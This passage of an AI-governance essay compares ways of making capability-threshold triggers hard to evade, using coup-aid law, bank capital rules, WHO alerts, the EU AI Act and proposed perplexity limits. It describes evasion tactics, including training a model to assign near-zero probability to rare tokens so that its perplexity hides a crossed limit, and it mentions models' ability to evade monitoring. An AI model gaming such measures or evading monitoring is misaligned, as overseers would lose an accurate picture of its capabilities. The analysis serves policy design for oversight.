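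Reviewers cannot realistically be free to publish everything, because some evidence would help attackers or competitors. They should at least be free to publish their conclusion, disclose that redactions exist and explain whether the redactions affect the conclusion. METR had these rights in November. A second reviewer with access to the same secret evidence could check METR's interpretation, which would make the arrangement more like Gujarat's back-checks.

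The power to open an inquiry is the least developed of these conditions. A developer can leave a model unexamined, as the State Department left many atrocities unexamined. The trust's right to request a review helps, but it covers only Risk Reports, and Anthropic decides which of its internal models are risky enough to include in one. A reviewer that could test any model in use at the company against any threshold in the policy would not have to wait for the company to raise the question.

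## Writing triggers that are harder to avoid

Even a reviewer who could open an inquiry at any time would have to apply the developer's rule, and many rules are easy to get around. A rule can let people decide whether its condition is met, what to do once it is, or both. Rules in foreign aid, banking, public health and European AI law limit these two choices in different combinations. All but the AI law have been in use long enough to show what officials do when a rule blocks the easiest way to avoid it.

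### A fixed duty with an optional finding

Since the mid-1980s, the laws that fund American foreign aid have barred most direct aid to a government after the military overthrows an elected leader. Aid can resume once the Secretary of State certifies that an elected government has taken office. For decades the law gave the president no general power to waive the ban.

On July 3, 2013, the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's elected president, and suspended the constitution. The head of the army announced it on television. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, and the ban would have stopped it. The law makes no exception for coups with popular support, though the army's supporters pointed to enormous protests against Morsi.

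On July 26 the State Department announced that it would not decide whether a coup had taken place. Its spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said that the law did not require a decision and that making one was not in the national interest. An unnamed official said, "We will just not say." Officials rarely admit so openly that they are withholding a finding because of its consequences. Over Rwanda, their predecessors had claimed to be studying the facts.

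When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, the State Department called it a coup the next day, noting that very little American aid went to Myanmar's government. After soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, the department took 11 weeks to do the same. The United States had about 1,000 troops in Niger and hoped that diplomacy would reverse the coup. That was a respectable reason to wait, but it had nothing to do with doubt about what had happened. In all three countries, soldiers had detained an elected leader and announced that they were in charge. The biggest difference was how much the United States would lose by calling it a coup.

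The ban on aid to Egypt failed partly because it was rigid. In October 2013, after security forces had killed more than 800 protesters in a single day, President Obama's administration withheld some aircraft, tanks and missiles. It could choose what to cut because it had avoided a coup finding. Congress then wrote Egypt an exemption, and for 2023 it added a general waiver that officials can use program by program. The waiver weakens the law but makes it easier for officials to make an honest finding. The Niger finding came after the waiver was added.

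A capability policy with a severe duty and no deadline for deciding would invite the same response. A deadline only partly solves the problem. Congress's 90-day deadline in 2015 produced a finding on ISIS but no answer on the Rohingya. A deadline works better if the rule also lists the permitted answers, including "we cannot tell", and sets a consequence for each.

### Numbers that trigger fixed steps

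American bank regulators have much less freedom. In the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks by their capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or the government's insurance fund have to, and sets out what regulators must do at each level.

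| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, no dividends |
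| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger step, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Normally closure or a government takeover within 90 days |

Regulators also use other ratios, and a bank's worst ratio decides its category. Banks have to report their figures every quarter, so a bank can't avoid a bad category by not measuring.

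This system did badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never gone through it. The regulators' inspectors general concluded the same year that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's capital falls when the bank recognizes that its loans have gone bad, which may be years after it made them. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized in its last quarterly report before it failed in 2023, partly because it did not have to subtract most of its bond losses from its capital.

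Officials could also avoid a numerical trigger by misstating the numbers, though numerical rules can make such avoidance easier to prove. In May 2008 the parent company of IndyMac, a California bank, put $18 million into it. A senior federal supervisor let IndyMac count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top category and free to take deposits through brokers. IndyMac failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general discovered the backdating within months because the records showed a date and an amount.

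The auditors wanted to keep the system and add earlier warning signs. AI developers face a similar problem when choosing what to measure. Proof from a real attack would come too late, but measures that change earlier, such as scores on written questions, are much less closely connected to the harm.

### An alarm with one setting

Under rules in force since 2007, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides, with advice from a committee of experts, whether to declare an outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern". Governments can ignore the recommendations that come with a declaration. But other countries often respond by restricting travel and trade, so the country that reported the outbreak may suffer.

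The WHO announced an outbreak of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014. In June, the medical charity Doctors Without Borders warned that the outbreak was out of control. The director-general declared an emergency on August 8, by which time more than 900 people had died. Senior officials had argued against a declaration in June, partly because it might anger the affected countries and damage their economies, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained the following year. A review panel recommended adding an intermediate level of alarm.

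The same difficulty came up with COVID-19. The committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and could not agree. Some members thought it was too early to use an alarm they described as "restrictive and binary". The declaration came a week later. Some of these members may simply have doubted the evidence, which was changing every day, but a lower alert level would have let them raise some alarm despite their doubts.

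In 2024 the WHO's member states added a level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one. It took effect for most of them in September 2025. Negotiators dropped a proposal for an early alert below the existing level. Declaring the lower level may now seem a little less drastic because it is no longer the highest, but officials who hesitate to declare it still have no milder option.

### A presumption that the developer must rebut

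The European Union's AI Act initially classifies general-purpose models by training compute rather than by capability. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

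The finding therefore involves little discretion, but the duties that follow involve more, because a developer can do well or badly at testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, securing it and reporting serious incidents. These duties have applied only since August 2025, so their record is too short to compare with decades of bank failures.

A compute threshold measures the resources used to train a model more than the danger the model poses. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute thresholds only as an initial filter to choose which models to examine more closely. Computing power is easy to measure and to forecast before training, but they call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk". In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, most experts agreed that a compute threshold alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable,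 and some warned that developers could game it.

New figures from Anthropic show that training compute can become a poor proxy for capability even when no one is gaming it. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, mainly through better algorithms. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to cover more Claude models and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

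*backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), points out that the disclosure is also bad news for enforcing an international agreement by monitoring large computing centers. If training a dangerous model takes less computing power every year, more of the places that could train one will escape notice. A reply in the thread cautions that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶.

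### Early warnings and duties in steps

A capability policy could include the lower level that the WHO's members rejected. Google's alert thresholds do this, and they have worked at least once. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as saying it was possible that a revised model would reach the critical level within months. Google therefore sped up its work on safeguards. It could say this publicly without admitting that the model was already dangerous, much as a government can act on a serious risk of genocide without declaring one.

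Newman and colleagues want thresholds to include a margin of safety for uncertainty, but they find it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do. An early-warning level moves the decision to a point where less is at stake. The developer can still dispute an alert or move the level, and if every new model sets off the alert, people will stop taking it seriously.

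Duties that rise in steps have a less obvious drawback. In the model of the judge's decision, they can raise the probability the judge requires before taking the later steps. With the model's original numbers, a single duty costs 10 and averts a harm of 100, and the judge declares a crossing at any probability above 0.67. Suppose the duty is split into a first step that costs 2 and averts 40 of the harm, and a second that costs 8 and averts the other 60. If the judge's losses from exposure divide in the same proportion as the harm, the judge will take the first step above 2/(4 + 2), or 0.33, but the second only above 8/(6 + 3), or 0.89.

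At a probability of 0.5, splitting the duty into two steps lowers the expected cost to society. The judge would have stayed silent about the single duty, at an expected cost of 50, but takes the first of the two steps, which reduces the expected cost to 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 32. At a probability of 0.8, the split raises the expected cost. The judge would have accepted the whole duty at a cost of 10, but now stops after the first step, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.8 × 60 = 50.

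Officials may stop at the milder step because it lets them appear to have acted, as they did over Rwanda by using the phrase "acts of genocide". A policy can reduce this risk by putting a time limit on the milder step, after which the stronger one follows automatically unless the developer shows that it is unnecessary. OpenAI went from a partial pause on Astra to a formal finding within a month, though its policy did not set that deadline.

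### Safeguards that start switched on

A default-on rule applies the rule-out standard from the start, so the developer has to meet that standard before removing the safeguards. The earlier free-test example shows how much this changes the value of testing. In that example, a test that would move the judge's belief from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0.1 raised the expected loss from 4.5 to 5.75, because a bad result forced a declaration.

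Suppose instead that safeguards costing 10 apply unless the judge shows that the probability is below 0.2. Without the test, the judge's cost is 10. With it, the judge has an even chance of keeping the safeguards, at a cost of 10, or removing them, at an expected cost of 1.5. The average is again 5.75, but the same test, with the same possible results, now lowers the judge's expected cost by 4.25 instead of raising it.

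The default gives the judge no reason to report the result honestly. A judge free to certify a model as safe would do so whenever 15 times the probability of a crossing is less than 10, which means whenever that probability is below the familiar bar of 0.67. If a bad result put the probability at 0.5, the judge could expect to lose 7.5 by certifying falsely and 10 by keeping the safeguards, and so would certify. If false certificates were likely to be discovered and to harm the judge severely, with q = 0.8 and R = 50, the expected loss from certifying would rise to 25 and the judge would keep the safeguards.

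Default-on safeguards therefore need either someone other than the developer to accept the certificate, as the Commission does in Europe, or a real penalty for a false one. They also have to be light enough for developers to tolerate. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections on through more than nine months of doubt, but those protections did not stop it from selling its models. A default that stopped all releases would give developers a strong reason to certify carelessly or lobby against the rule.

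### Dates, reasons and dissent

A fixed calendar for testing prevents a developer from postponing an awkward test indefinitely. It also covers models that only the developer's own staff use, which a rule tied to public release would miss. Schuett and colleagues asked experts when to check for crossings, and the most popular of six answers was before deployment, followed by regular intervals. Banks routinely work to a fixed calendar, but their accountants measure things they have measured for a century, whereas AI testers often need new tests. Anthropic rushed to meet its three-month deadline, which suggests that a developer could satisfy a calendar with poor work. A model can also change a great deal between two test dates, so a calendar also needs a trigger for a large jump in ability or training.

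Requiring published reasons for a negative finding would rule out the State Department's answer on Egypt. It would also let outsiders examine the reasoning. Critics could object to Anthropic's one-sided follow-up interviews about Claude Opus 4.6 because the company had described them. But publication did not prevent the one-sidedness, and a developer that expects criticism may write less. The reasons would be most useful if the developer had to include the strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed and name a result that would have changed its answer. A developer could still redact the important parts, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence in November.

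Protections for dissenters address a different problem, which is that leaders may never hear an unwelcome view or may punish whoever raises it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The State Department has had a formal dissent channel since the 1970s, but the dissent over Bosnia showed that an objection can go on record without changing the outcome.

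Anonymity might have made more difference in Anthropic's survey. If the company had not known who the five dissenters were, it would have had to accept the answers or question everyone again, not just those five. But it also could not have asked the dissenters privately whether they had misread the question.

### Stating the threshold as a risk

All these designs still require someone to say what a model can do. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. For example, it might limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries use such limits. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain treats a nuclear plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one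 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A published limit of this kind makes it harder for a developer to first learn how risky its model is and then decide that this much risk is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues warn that it may encourage developers to produce artificially low risk estimates. Many experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey shared this concern and thought that companies might do this unintentionally.

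Small changes to several estimates can bring a model under a risk limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. A developer estimates a 50% chance that a capable group will attempt an attack, a 20% chance that the model would make the difference, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplied together, these give a 2% risk, twice the limit. If staff lower each estimate by a quarter, the risk falls to about 0.8% and the model is under the limit. None of the three changes would look outrageous by itself, and the developer has no record of past catastrophes to check them against, whereas aircraft makers can compare their estimates with a long history of flights.

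Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. That way, people would decide how much risk is acceptable before they knew which model the answer would affect.

### Limits based on perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit that requires no tests for dangerous abilities. It relies on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would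 have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own perplexity figures on November 22 and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

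A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal did not specify where to set the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The proposal is the reverse of the coup law, because its finding is fairly definite but triggers hardly any duty.

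A developer could report that it had reached a perplexity limit without calling its model dangerous. No one would have to recruit experts, guess at attackers' skills or argue about elicitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that the measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

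A perplexity limit can miss large differences in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz also reads OpenAI's own graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart.

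In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that the leading companies' models behave similarly, but if they do, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

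Kaplan's second objection, the most directly relevant to avoidance, is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort or expense, and without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company training a model never to write the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give some tokens a probability of zero.

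A subtler version would be to train the model with a loss of 0.69 to give one token in every thousand a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. Each of those tokens would have a loss of about 115, so the average loss would rise to about 0.81. The model would then appear to be well short of the 0.7 limit it had already crossed, and it would be almost as useful as before.

Honest developers could also get different numbers for similar models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to a limit. People at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for. The tokenization difference gives Anthropic a reason to dislike a crude version of the rule, but Kaplan's objections don't depend on it. The evidence for the first objection comes from OpenAI's models.

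Larsen and colleagues still prefer a perplexity limit to a promise to write a good safety case, because it involves a concrete number. They would want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal abilities the company had hidden. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken. On balance they support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

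Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misaligned behavior may be greater. According to 凤凰网, he would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger, but they require the judgments that perplexity was meant to avoid. Anthropic has already had trouble defining the last measure.

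A perplexity limit makes most sense as an early warning. A model whose perplexity fell to the limit would get an outside review that the developer could not decline, but a perplexity above the limit would not clear a model. A score that understated a model's capability would then delay the review, but the other triggers would still apply.

### What each design gains and gives up

The evidence for these designs is uneven. The banking and coup-aid rules have been used for decades but concern different decisions. The AI examples are more relevant, but they mostly come from one or two companies over two years.

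| Design | Avoidance it blocks | New way round it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps tied to numbers | Leniency after a bad result | Adjusting the number; choosing one that moves late | Strong, from bank failures after 2008 |
| Early-warning level | Waiting for proof of a crossing | Disputing or moving the alert; treating it as routine | Limited: Google's 2025 alert is one good example |
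| Duties in steps | Silence to escape a single heavy duty | Stopping at the mildest step | Moderate: the WHO's record shows the need, but the benefit depends on how the steps are built |
| Safeguards on by default | Skipping the test | A false certificate of safety; weak default safeguards | Moderate: ASL-3 held, but it was fairly cheap |
| Fixed testing calendar | Leaving a model unexamined | Rushed tests; large changes between dates | Good in banking, thin in AI |
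| Deadline and published reasons | Declining to answer | Vague wording; redaction | Mixed: Congress's 2015 deadline produced one clear answer out of two |
| Protected dissent | Hiding or punishing objections | Hearing the objection and overruling it | Weak |
| Risk threshold | Deciding afterward that the risk is acceptable | Low estimates | Good where failures are well recorded; untested for AI catastrophes |
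| Presumption based on computing power | Arguing over what the model can do before any duty applies | More efficient training; a claimed exception | Strong that capable models can need less computing power; too early to judge the European rule |
| Perplexity limit | Arguing over tests for dangerous abilities | Worsening the score on purpose; relying on reinforcement learning | Good evidence for the objections; nobody has yet tried a limit |
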